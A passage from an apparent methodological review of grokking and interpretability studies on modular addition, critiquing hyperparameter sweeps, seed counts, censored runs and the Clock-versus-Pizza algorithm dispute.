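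All four phases appeared on each of these maps. Fast decoders memorised when weight decay was low and could not fit the training data when it was high. Grokking formed a band between comprehension and memorisation. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking is probably an undesirable result of badly tuned hyperparameters, which changes the question from why networks generalise late to why these settings slow them down.

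A narrower grid would have led to other conclusions. If the researchers had tried only fast decoders with little weight decay, they would have seen memorisation everywhere and might have decided that the network could not learn the rule. With a coarse grid, they could have missed the grokking band and found a sharp border between networks that generalise promptly and networks that never do. For the p = 53 networks of Nanda and colleagues, for example, a search that stopped at a weight decay of 1 would have found no generalisation.

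The borders also depend on definitions. The division run that made grokking famous would count as memorisation in the table above, because it had not generalised by step 100,000. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) instead counts a run as grokking if it ends with at least 95% accuracy on both training and unseen questions but was below 50% on unseen questions when it first reached 95% on the training set. A network that was at 40% on unseen questions at that moment and passed 95% some 600 steps later would count as grokking under this rule, but Liu and colleagues would probably call it comprehension. The size of the problem matters too. In the newer maps, the memorisation cells disappeared when the modulus was raised from 97 to 1,997, and grokking was mainly visible at intermediate sizes.

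Some of the maps rest on very little test data. The toy addition task has 55 different sums, and 45 are used for training, so each of the remaining ten is worth ten percentage points of test accuracy. A map with one colour per cell also can't show how often another seed would give a different phase, and such differences are most likely near a border between phases. On compute, Liu and colleagues reported that all experiments ran on two NVIDIA A6000 processors "within a few days", which is vague but implies a total of perhaps 100 to 200 processor-hours.

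### Does grokking need weight decay?

The claim that grokking needs weight decay shows how a conclusion can change as researchers search more settings. The early evidence for this claim was good. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. However, they plotted only one unregularised run, which they called typical, and did not say how many others they had trained.

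*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposes that the overall size of the weights explains grokking. Training loss is low for all sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data straight away, but it generalises only after weight decay has slowly shrunk the weights into that range.

Other experiments gave similar results. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), a linear model trained without a weight penalty had not grokked after a million passes through the data, in a plot based on five runs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports five seeds per setting on addition modulo 31. Without weight decay, none of the five generalised in 15,000 passes, while every run with a nonzero weight decay of up to 0.003 did. At 0.01, the networks failed to fit the training set, and the researchers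 reported excluding those runs.

Yet the division run of Power and colleagues had already grokked without weight decay, with more data than the networks of Nanda and colleagues and 25 times as many steps. Later studies added other exceptions. The network in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) generalised late with zero weight decay when the researchers multiplied its initial weights by eight. Several groups also saw grokking without regularisation in shallow networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

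Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explained why the results disagreed. Their account starts from the formula for cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here z_k is the network's score for answer k, and y is the correct answer. The fraction, called the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. Once the network gets every training question right, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which doesn't change its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that from then on, the weight updates point largely in the direction that enlarges the scores.

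The scores then grow until the computer's arithmetic fails. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so adding anything much smaller than a ten-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. If the correct answer's score exceeds another's by 17, the other answer's term is e⁻¹⁷ (about 0.00000004) times the size of the correct one, and rounding removes it from the sum. When rounding removes all the other terms, the computed loss is exactly zero and the question no longer provides a training signal for the correct answer. The authors call this Softmax Collapse. If it affects most training questions before the network has found the general rule, the network stays stuck without it.

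To test this, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, at different numerical precisions. Where generalisation had begun, it stopped when the collapse set in, and this happened later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. When they trained on only 40% of the questions, the collapse came before any progress, even at 64 bits. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

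$$s(x) = x + 1 \ \text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1-x} \ \text{ for } x < 0$$

With this change, the networks grokked on 40% of the questions without weight decay. Their weights grew substantially during grokking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights must shrink before a network can generalise.

In a second test, they changed the optimiser. If θ is the list of all weights and g the gradient, which gives the direction of the next correction, their method removes the part of g that would only stretch or shrink θ:

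$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

Networks trained this way generalised almost as soon as they fitted the training data. On this account, weight decay helps because it pulls the weights back along the same direction, which keeps the scores from growing too large. Squared error has a similar effect, since a score that overshoots its target increases the loss.

These interventions make the account more convincing than a correlation would. But Prieto and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used for their grokking curves, although they report using three or five for their experiments on images and text. One clear run is enough to show that grokking can happen without weight decay, but to show that numerical collapse is what usually prevents it, they would need to report how often networks collapse and how often the remedy works. The account also leaves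 some cases open. For instance, networks with more than one hidden layer trained with squared error still failed to generalise without regularisation.

The original claim still holds in a narrower form. Small networks trained on 30% to 40% of the questions for tens of thousands of steps, with cross-entropy loss and 32-bit arithmetic, rarely generalise unless weight decay or something similar constrains them. Early studies fixed the numerical precision and the loss function rather than searching over them.

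### Weight decay under different optimisers

The same value of weight decay can have very different effects in different studies. Nanda and colleagues used 1 and sometimes 5, while 0.01 was enough to keep the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* from learning their training data. The optimiser is a likely reason. AdamW shrinks the weights directly, whereas Adam usually adds weight decay to the gradient and then rescales the gradient, which can greatly amplify a small value once the other gradients are close to zero. Readers can therefore learn little from a range of weight decays unless they also know the optimiser.

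Narrow searches also weaken claims about faster training. *NeuralGrok* (2025) compares a new method for speeding up grokking with standard training. For standard training, the researchers tried weight decays of 0.01 and 0.001 and used the smaller because the larger failed on all four tasks. They also used 0.001 for a rival method because 0.01 prevented it from learning one task, even though 0.01 made it grok faster on some others, including addition modulo 97. Part of the new method's advantage could therefore come from poorly tuned competitors. Prieto and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing their optimiser against the best weight decay from a sweep.

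### How much the outcome varies between seeds

Estimates of how much grokking time varies between seeds differ widely. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran each of ten configurations with five seeds. The standard deviation of grokking time, as a percentage of the mean, had a median of 8% across the configurations. The highest value, 18%, came from a configuration near the edge of the grokking region, where it can be a matter of chance whether a run generalises within the budget of 150,000 steps.

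The study also attributes only 1% to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time to the random initial weights. Most of the remaining variance comes from differences between settings, so the percentage depends on how wide a range of settings the researchers searched. The same variation between seeds would make up a larger share in a narrower sweep, so the low percentage does not mean that seeds hardly matter.

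*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports 13 seeds at a single setting. It compares them by a fitted rate constant rather than by grokking time, and that constant varied by 32%. The median was 0.27 and the middle half of the runs lay between 0.27 and 0.42, so the distribution is skewed and a symmetric error bar would describe it badly.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs. It uses a transformer with 11,856 parameters and reports the share of seeds that succeeded instead of an average time. On addition modulo 10, the share was 20% without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. A sweep that ended at 0.1 would have suggested that more weight decay is always better, and a comparison of only 0 and 1 would have suggested that it does harm.

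The paper reports ten seeds for each of these values, but 27% cannot come from ten runs. The 27% matches a count of 81 out of 300 reported elsewhere in the same study. A 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51% for 2 successes in 10, and from 22% to 32% for 81 in 300. The data therefore don't show that a weight decay of 0.01 is better than none, although the rise to 90% is clear.

Ootani also trained 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how the last digits are rounded. This changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds, but the total number of successes changed only from 74 to 81. Switching from a central processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, with 86 successes on one and 85 on the other. The success rate therefore seems robust to thread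 count and device, but people may need to know both, as well as the seed, to reproduce an individual run.

Before Ootani ran these larger comparisons, changing the thread count had appeared to lower the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics processor had appeared to lower it from 95% to 45%. Both effects disappeared in comparisons that paired runs by seed.

These rates may not generalise. A run counted as a success if its best accuracy on unseen questions reached 70%, with or without a delay. Successful runs had a fairly small gap between training and test accuracy, so many of them might count as comprehension on the maps described above. The training set held 80 of the 100 possible questions, leaving at most 20 for testing, so one or two answers could change whether a run counted as a success. Ootani also checked thresholds of 60% and 80%. Across thresholds, the number of seeds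 whose outcome changed with the thread count stayed between 45 and 62, but the number that changed with the device ranged from 8 to 23.

### Runs that never generalise

If a run has not generalised when training stops, the researcher knows only that its grokking time, if it has one, exceeds the training budget. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and leaving it out can reverse a comparison of average grokking times.

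Suppose researchers train ten networks at each of two settings, for up to 40,000 steps. At setting A, all ten generalise, after 15,000 steps on average. At setting B, four generalise, after 8,000, 9,000, 10,000 and 13,000 steps, and the other six do not generalise before training ends.

| Summary | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time of the runs that generalised | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs that generalised within 40,000 steps | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
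| Median time over all runs | about 15,000 | over 40,000 |
| Mean time, counting failures as 40,000 | 15,000 | 28,000 |

A paper that gave only the first line would recommend setting B. The problem is worst near the edge of the grokking region, where researchers often work because the delay is long and easy to see. As conditions get harder, the slowest runs reach the limit and drop out of the average, so the mean of the remaining runs rises too little or even falls, and their spread shrinks. If the 18% figure in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* leaves out runs that reached the limit, it understates the variation.

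The measure in the last line of the table is legitimate only if the authors state the step limit and use the same one for both settings. With a limit of 100,000 steps and the same six failures, the figure for setting B would rise to 64,000. The median is less sensitive to the limit. Power and colleagues used the median of seven runs, which can be calculated as long as at least four of them generalise.

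The simplest complete report gives the count, the budget and the individual times: "4 of 10 runs generalised within 40,000 steps, after 8, 9, 10 and 13 thousand." With many runs, a curve showing the share that have not yet generalised at each step contains the same information. If some runs stopped earlier than others, for instance because a machine failed, researchers can estimate this share with the Kaplan–Meier formula from medical statistics:

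$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here n_i is the number of runs still training that have not generalised just before time t_i, and d_i is the number that generalise at that time. The formula assumes that runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to their chance of generalising, so it gives wrong answers if researchers stop the runs that look hopeless.

Maps over many settings can mark failures separately. The diagrams of grokking time in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) leave a region white where accuracy never reaches 95%, so readers don't mistake a failure for a long delay. Separating networks that memorised their training data from those that never fitted it also helps, because the first group may need more time or data, while the second may need less weight decay or a different learning rate.

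When a study reports that a network never generalized, it usually means that the network did not generalize within the training budget. The division run, for example, started to generalize only after 100,000 steps. The work of Prieto and colleagues suggests that researchers can sometimes tell a stuck network from a slow one by recording the share of training questions whose computed loss is exactly zero. If that share is high, the network has little training signal left and is probably stuck, so more steps are unlikely to help. A network that is still receiving corrections might only be slow.

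## The Clock and Pizza dispute over modular addition

Nanda and colleagues repeatedly found versions of one trigonometric algorithm in networks trained on modular addition. This supported the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms whatever their seed or architecture. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then described a second algorithm for the same task, which they called the Pizza, and named the first the Clock. They reported that a network's settings largely determine which of the two it learns. In 2025 a group based mainly at McGill University retrained the same architectures many times and concluded that the two algorithms are the same.

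Part of this dispute is about definitions. The rest depends on how many networks each group trained, which ones they left out, and what they counted as an independent observation.

### Adding angles and averaging points

Both algorithms start from the circle described earlier, where the number a is at angle wa. On a clock face, where p = 12, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, measured clockwise from the top.

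The Clock adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock, and 10 + 3 does leave 1 after division by 12. To do this, the network multiplies cosines and sines, as in the main model of Nanda and colleagues, and gives each candidate answer c the score, or logit,

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The multiplication combines a value that depends on a with one that depends on b. A transformer can do this with attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. Attention uses the tokens to compute how much of each one's information to pass on, then multiplies the information by that amount.

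The Pizza needs no such multiplication. It averages the two points, and trigonometry gives the position of the midpoint:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

Here E_a is the point for a. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. For 6 and 7, which also add to 1, it lies near the rim at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, since 390° is the same direction as 30°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which pair of opposite "slices" contains the midpoint.

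Absolute values are enough to double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t. Networks can easily produce absolute values with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhong and colleagues took apart one network without attention weight by weight, and found 44 neurons sharing this job for a single circle. The resulting score is

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

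The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the score is low when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 3 and 9, 1 and 7, and 2 and 8 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their answers differ. When p is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for p = 59 the worst pairs get less than 3% of the full score. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

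Zhong and colleagues first compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which passes on the same amount of every token and so cannot multiply. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

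Compared one circle at a time with the scores of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula would still explain about 80% if the scores followed the Pizza formula perfectly, because the two formulas differ only by one factor, so the 75% figure doesn't suggest that the network was partly a Clock.

### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

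To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the two inputs:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

Q_abc is the network's score for answer c to the question a + b, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way. S is a random sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so moving either point has the same effect and s_g is 1. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. For the Clock formula exactly as written, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. The measured s_g was 0.99 for the constant-attention network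 and 0.33 for the one with ordinary attention.

Distance irrelevance measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

L_{i,j} is the score the network gives to the correct answer for i + j. The numerator of q is the typical spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference d, and the denominator is the spread among all pairs. If the difference almost determines the score, as in the Pizza, q is close to 0. The constant-attention network had a q of 0.17, and the other network had a q of 0.85. A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same score, so both spreads would be zero and q would be undefined. The measure therefore depends on the imperfections of real networks.

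Both measures need a threshold. Zhong and colleagues describe values of q from 0 to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and values from 0.4 to 1 as typical of the Clock. In their main figure, however, they draw the boundary at 0.6 for distance irrelevance and 98% for gradient symmetricity, without explaining the choice. A network with q = 0.5 would be on the Clock side of the 0.4 cutoff but on the Pizza side of the 0.6 cutoff.

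### The sweep over attention and width

To move gradually from one architecture to the other, Zhong and colleagues introduced a hyperparameter α, the attention rate. They replaced the attention matrix M, which holds the amounts passed between tokens, with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 it has constant attention. They trained three sets of networks, drawing α uniformly between 0 and 1 each time. One set had a single layer and a width of 128. Another had a single layer and widths drawn log-uniformly from 32 to 512, so that each doubling of the width was equally likely. The last had two, three or four layers and a width of 128.

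The remaining settings were the same throughout. Each network trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible questions for 20,000 passes, with the whole training set in each step. The optimiser was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. Zhong and colleagues removed runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on the remaining 20% of questions. They say most runs met this threshold but do not give the number that failed.

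One-layer networks of width 128 tended to learn the Pizza when the attention rate was low and the Clock when it was high. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock, and the boundary between the two regions was nearly a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that wide networks rely more on their ordinary layers because those layers gain more from extra width than attention does. The pattern also appeared with a different activation function, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to each question.

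"The Clock and the Pizza" reports using 226 days on NVIDIA V100 processors for the whole project and says a replication should take much less. This is the total requested in the NeurIPS checklist, but the paper doesn't give the total number of runs. Readers can't work that out from the compute, because 226 days (5,424 hours) is enough for about 5,400 one-hour runs or 65,000 five-minute runs.

### The networks missing from the main figure

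Many successful networks did not place the numbers on clean circles. Zhong and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms that do, so they kept only networks that scored at least 0.995 on a third measure, circularity. It measures how closely each of the first four principal components of the embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, follows a single wave, and the score is 1 if all four do so perfectly.

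| Layers | Networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The main figure shows only one-layer networks that passed. Its caption mentions the condition, and an appendix gives the percentages and plots the unfiltered runs, which look noisier. This is much better disclosure than in the imaginary study described earlier, where researchers left out six muddled networks out of ten without telling anyone. Still, a reader who sees only the main figure could easily conclude that one-layer networks learn either the Clock or the Pizza, when about two thirds could not be classified as either.

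The filter also affects some settings more than others, because non-circular networks appeared particularly at low attention rates. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 200 runs pass the filter at an attention rate near 0.1, and 100 of 200 pass near 0.9. If all 40 are Pizzas and all 100 are Clocks, the filtered figure would show a perfect division, but it would omit the most common outcome at the low rate, which occurred in 160 of 200 runs.

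McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the non-circular networks are not doing anything unusual. A plot of one principal component against another forms a circle only if both follow waves of the same frequency. In a network they trained on addition modulo 91, plotting a component with frequency 35 against one with frequency 8 produced a tangled loop, even though each component came from an ordinary group of neurons with a single frequency.

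This explains the strange shapes but can't fully explain why networks failed the filter. Circularity scores each component separately, so two clean waves of different frequencies would both get the maximum score. A network might fail if two of its circles were about equally strong, because a principal component can then mix their waves. McCracken and colleagues analysed their own networks and did not count how many of the rejected ones had such circles. A Fourier transform of the rejected networks' embeddings would separate mixed waves and give this count without retraining.

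### Seeds and settings in a random sweep

Each run in the sweep had its own attention rate and seed, and in one of the three sets its own width as well. Random sampling locates a boundary efficiently, and with enough runs, those with almost equal settings can serve as repeats. But where such runs include both Clocks and Pizzas, readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the seed or from a boundary more irregular than the fitted line.

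Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice of algorithm to both hyperparameters and initial weights. The closest they come to varying only the seed is an experiment with a width of 1,024 and full attention. The trend in their sweep suggested that a network this wide could learn the Pizza even with full attention, and "after several tries" they found one that did. They don't say how many tries it took or what the other networks learned, so the experiment shows that a network can learn the Pizza at that setting but not how often this happens.

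Repeating seeds at fixed settings would provide the missing frequencies. Running 20 seeds at each of five attention rates would take 100 runs. If 12 of 20 networks at one rate learned the Pizza algorithm, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. If all 20 did, the true rate of other outcomes could still be as high as 14%. Comparing these rates across settings would show whether the transition is sharp for every seed or the odds shift gradually.

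The filter increases the number of training runs such an experiment needs. At the overall pass rate, 20 one-layer runs would leave about seven circular networks. Researchers who wanted 20 circular networks per setting would need about 58 runs with one layer and about 330 with four. They would also learn what fraction of networks the filter removes at each setting.

### Repeated seeds and a common template

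McCracken and colleagues ran a sweep with repeated seeds on ordinary networks without attention and on Zhong and colleagues' two architectures, with one to four layers. For each architecture and depth, they trained 10 seeds at every combination of 10 learning rates and a list of weight decays. The printed list has 19 entries, but three values appear twice. The 16 distinct values would make 1,600 networks for each architecture and depth.

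They tested whether each first-layer neuron adds up two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b:

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa+\varphi_L)+\cos(wb+\varphi_R)$$

The phases φ_L and φ_R set where each wave peaks. McCracken and colleagues fitted this formula to the input each neuron receives before its ReLU, replaced the real values with the fitted ones, and checked whether the network still answered every question correctly. A setting passed only if all ten of its networks did. For the later layers of the transformers, they had to add terms in a + b to the formula. A large share of the settings passed in all three architectures.

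If all ten runs at one setting succeed, an alternative could still occur in up to 26% of runs at that setting, but the same outcome at many neighbouring settings makes such a high rate much less plausible. Testing many settings also shows where the description fails, which a single well-chosen setting could not show.

In another experiment, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks for each architecture at each of four widths. They saved only networks with at least 99.9999% accuracy, which means no errors on 3,481 questions, but they don't say how many runs this excluded. A single frequency described each neuron better in wider networks.

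Their largest experiments used 100,000 seeds each for ordinary networks on addition modulo 89 and modulo 91. All frequencies appeared about equally often. Around a quarter of runs contained neurons that combine several frequencies. At that rate, a study of five seeds would have about a 24% chance of including no such run.

McCracken and colleagues conclude that all these networks follow one template, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in the networks favours a set of candidate answers, though only approximately, and the correct answer is the one that all frequencies favour. A handful of frequencies is enough, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

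The template does not specify how a network computes its waves. A network that multiplies its inputs and one that averages them both fit the template, so it covers the Clock and the Pizza without showing that they work the same way.

### A test based on phases

Some of the same researchers made a more direct comparison. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues' two architectures implement the same algorithm. The 2025 preprint of the paper describes the experiments as follows.

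The test starts from the two-wave formula for neurons. If the phases are equal (both φ), the formula simplifies to

$$N(a,b) = 2\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)$$

A neuron of this kind depends only on the midpoint of the two inputs, just as in the Pizza. It is most active when both waves peak together, which is at a = b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore recorded the inputs a and b that activated each neuron most. If these inputs lie on the diagonal a = b, the phases are equal. As a check, they repeated the analysis with the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak.

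They did this for the two transformers and for two networks without attention. One of these, MLP-Add, adds the two embeddings before processing them, and the other, MLP-Concat, receives them side by side. Neurons in both transformers and in MLP-Add concentrated on the diagonal, while those in MLP-Concat were spread out.

To measure how different two architectures are, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions X and Y:

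$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

The function k is large when two points are close together, x and x′ are random points from X, and y and y′ are random points from Y. If the distributions are identical, points from different distributions are as close on average as points from the same one, and the distance is zero. The preprint's appendix gives these distances, including some for the measures that Zhong and colleagues had defined:

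| Architectures compared | Peak positions of neurons | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| MLP-Concat and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
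| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two transformers are the closest pair in every column. In the peak positions column, the distance between them is 12% of the largest distance.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined the shape of the representation as a whole. For each frequency, they used the activations of all neurons with that frequency as coordinates, so that each of the 3,481 questions became a point. A program counted the holes in this cloud of points. A filled disc has none, a circle has one, and the surface of a doughnut has two independent loops and an enclosed space. Neurons with equal phases should produce a disc, and neurons with unrelated phases should produce a doughnut. If the first layer had already added the angles, as the Clock does, it should produce a circle.

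Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 100 seeds for each model with one, two or three layers. In the first layer, the two transformers and MLP-Add mostly produced discs, while MLP-Concat produced doughnuts. From the second layer on, the transformers produced discs or circles, and the version with ordinary attention produced slightly fewer discs. The final scores should form a ring, but the program sometimes reported a disc. The researchers inspected an unstated number of these cases by hand and attributed all of them to holes too small for the program to detect.

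### What counts as the same algorithm

The distances for gradient symmetricity support Zhong and colleagues. The distance between the two transformers is 0.775, which is 57% of the largest distance in its column. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe it as small in their text, but they label it a "very strong difference" in their table. They are right that neither measure classifies every network correctly, since the two groups overlap, but a measure can still show that two architectures usually differ.

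The distance irrelevance results support the reanalysis, with a distance of only 17% of the largest. Zhong and colleagues had called distance irrelevance the decisive measure for identifying a Pizza. But their appendix reports high distance irrelevance in a network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side, so a high value does not show that attention is multiplying the inputs.

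The two groups also examine different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in the output scores, not by the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues base their phase test on the first layer, but a network could average the inputs there and still carry out Clock-like operations later. In the workshop abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report this combination in both architectures, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and in the scores. Zhong and colleagues had also suggested that hybrids exist, and saw a Pizza-like pattern fade as a network with full attention trained.

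The difference matters for predicting which questions a damaged network will get wrong. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the constant-attention network failed when the inputs differed by certain amounts, while the other network did not. For a general theory of how networks learn modular addition, the shared structure may be more useful. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes this approach, describing how two-layer networks align their phases and combine frequencies by a kind of majority vote. Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the reanalysis.

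### Gaps in the reanalysis's reporting

The reanalysis used different training conditions from the original study. Its networks trained on 90% of the questions in batches of 59, with the Adam optimiser and a much smaller weight penalty. Zhong and colleagues had found that the algorithm depends on the settings, so networks with ordinary attention might resemble Pizzas under the new conditions and still be Clocks under the old ones. To rule this out, researchers would have to apply the phase test to networks trained as in the original study. McCracken and colleagues took a step towards this by loading two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and showing that their neurons follow similar waves. They plotted only a few neurons, and the comparison was possible only because the original networks were public.

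The preprint is also inconsistent about basic numbers. The main text describes 703 networks from four architectures, but the appendix describes 703 of each architecture, for a total of 2,812. The list of hyperparameters gives 1,024 neurons per layer for all models, but a later appendix gives 512. The main distance between the two transformers is 0.0237 in the text and 0.0338 in the appendix.

The disagreement about distance does not change the conclusion, because both values are small compared with the others. The number of neurons could matter more. Zhong and colleagues' networks of width 128 had 512 neurons in this layer. If they are right that larger ordinary layers favour the Pizza, doubling that number would make networks with ordinary attention more Pizza-like, as the reanalysis found.

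Each architecture also had its own settings:

| Architecture | Learning rate | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.00075 | 0.000025 |
| Constant attention | 0.00025 | 0.000001 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

The weight penalty is 25 times as large for ordinary attention as for constant attention, and the preprint does not explain how the researchers chose these values. The comparison is probably fair if they picked settings that reached full accuracy quickly, but if they tried several and looked at the representations before choosing, the similarity could partly reflect their choice. Because the settings differ, a difference between architectures could also come from the learning rate or the penalty. Training both transformers over the same grid of settings, as McCracken and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

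### Neurons mistaken for independent samples

To test whether the architectures differ in their peak positions, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues drew 20,000 neurons from each. They shuffled the architecture labels 50,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels gave a distance as large as the observed one. Nearly all the p-values were zero to four decimal places. This test treats every neuron as an independent observation, but neurons from the same run are not independent and often share a frequency.

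Treating neurons from the same network as independent samples can make a chance difference look significant. As an invented example, suppose two architectures each produce neurons far from the diagonal in one run out of five. Researchers train five networks of each kind, with 1,000 neurons per network, and by chance two of the first five have off-diagonal neurons and none of the other five do. If they count neurons, they compare 2,000 out of 5,000 with 0 out of 5,000, and the p-value is practically zero. If they count networks, they compare 2 out of 5 with 0 out of 5, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.44. Measuring more neurons per network would make the first p-value even smaller, although the architectures don't differ in how often they produce such neurons.

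Statisticians who survey people in households or schools have a formula for this. If a sample of N comes in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, then for estimating an average it is worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. If neurons in the same network had a correlation of just 0.1, then 20,000 neurons from 703 networks would be worth about 5,300 independent ones. From 176 networks, they would be worth about 1,600. Readers therefore need to know which number of networks is correct to judge the p-values. One of the comparisons between the two transformers, based on the centres of activity, has a p-value of 0.0084, and this might not remain significant in an analysis by network.

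The p-values do not support the main claim in any case, because a small p-value is evidence that two architectures differ, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the transformers are nearly the same. Their argument depends on the distance being small, but the preprint gives no margin of error for it. Gradient symmetricity, by contrast, gives one average per network, so the test of those averages uses the run as the unit of replication, and it shows a clear difference.

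The researchers could correct this without training new networks, as long as they recorded which network each neuron came from. To get a valid p-value, they would shuffle the architecture labels between networks, keeping each network's neurons together. To get a margin of error, they would draw networks at random with replacement, include all the neurons of each network drawn, recalculate the distance, and repeat this about a thousand times. The spread of the results would show how much the distance depends on which seeds they trained. This spread would need careful interpretation when the distance is near zero, because drawing some networks twice tends to push small distances upwards.

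A simpler check would be to split the networks of one architecture into two random halves and measure the distance between the halves. If the halves are often 0.03 apart, then a distance of 0.0237 or 0.0338 between groups of the same size from the two architectures is ordinary variation between seeds. If the halves are rarely more than 0.005 apart, the architectures differ in their phases, though only slightly.

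## Group multiplication: whether different seeds learn the same algorithm

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Modular addition is one example, and other groups give researchers related tasks. The most studied of these uses the permutations of five objects. Three teams trained nearly the same small network on it, 50, 128 and 100 times respectively, and reached three different accounts of what the network computes.

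### Permutations as matrices

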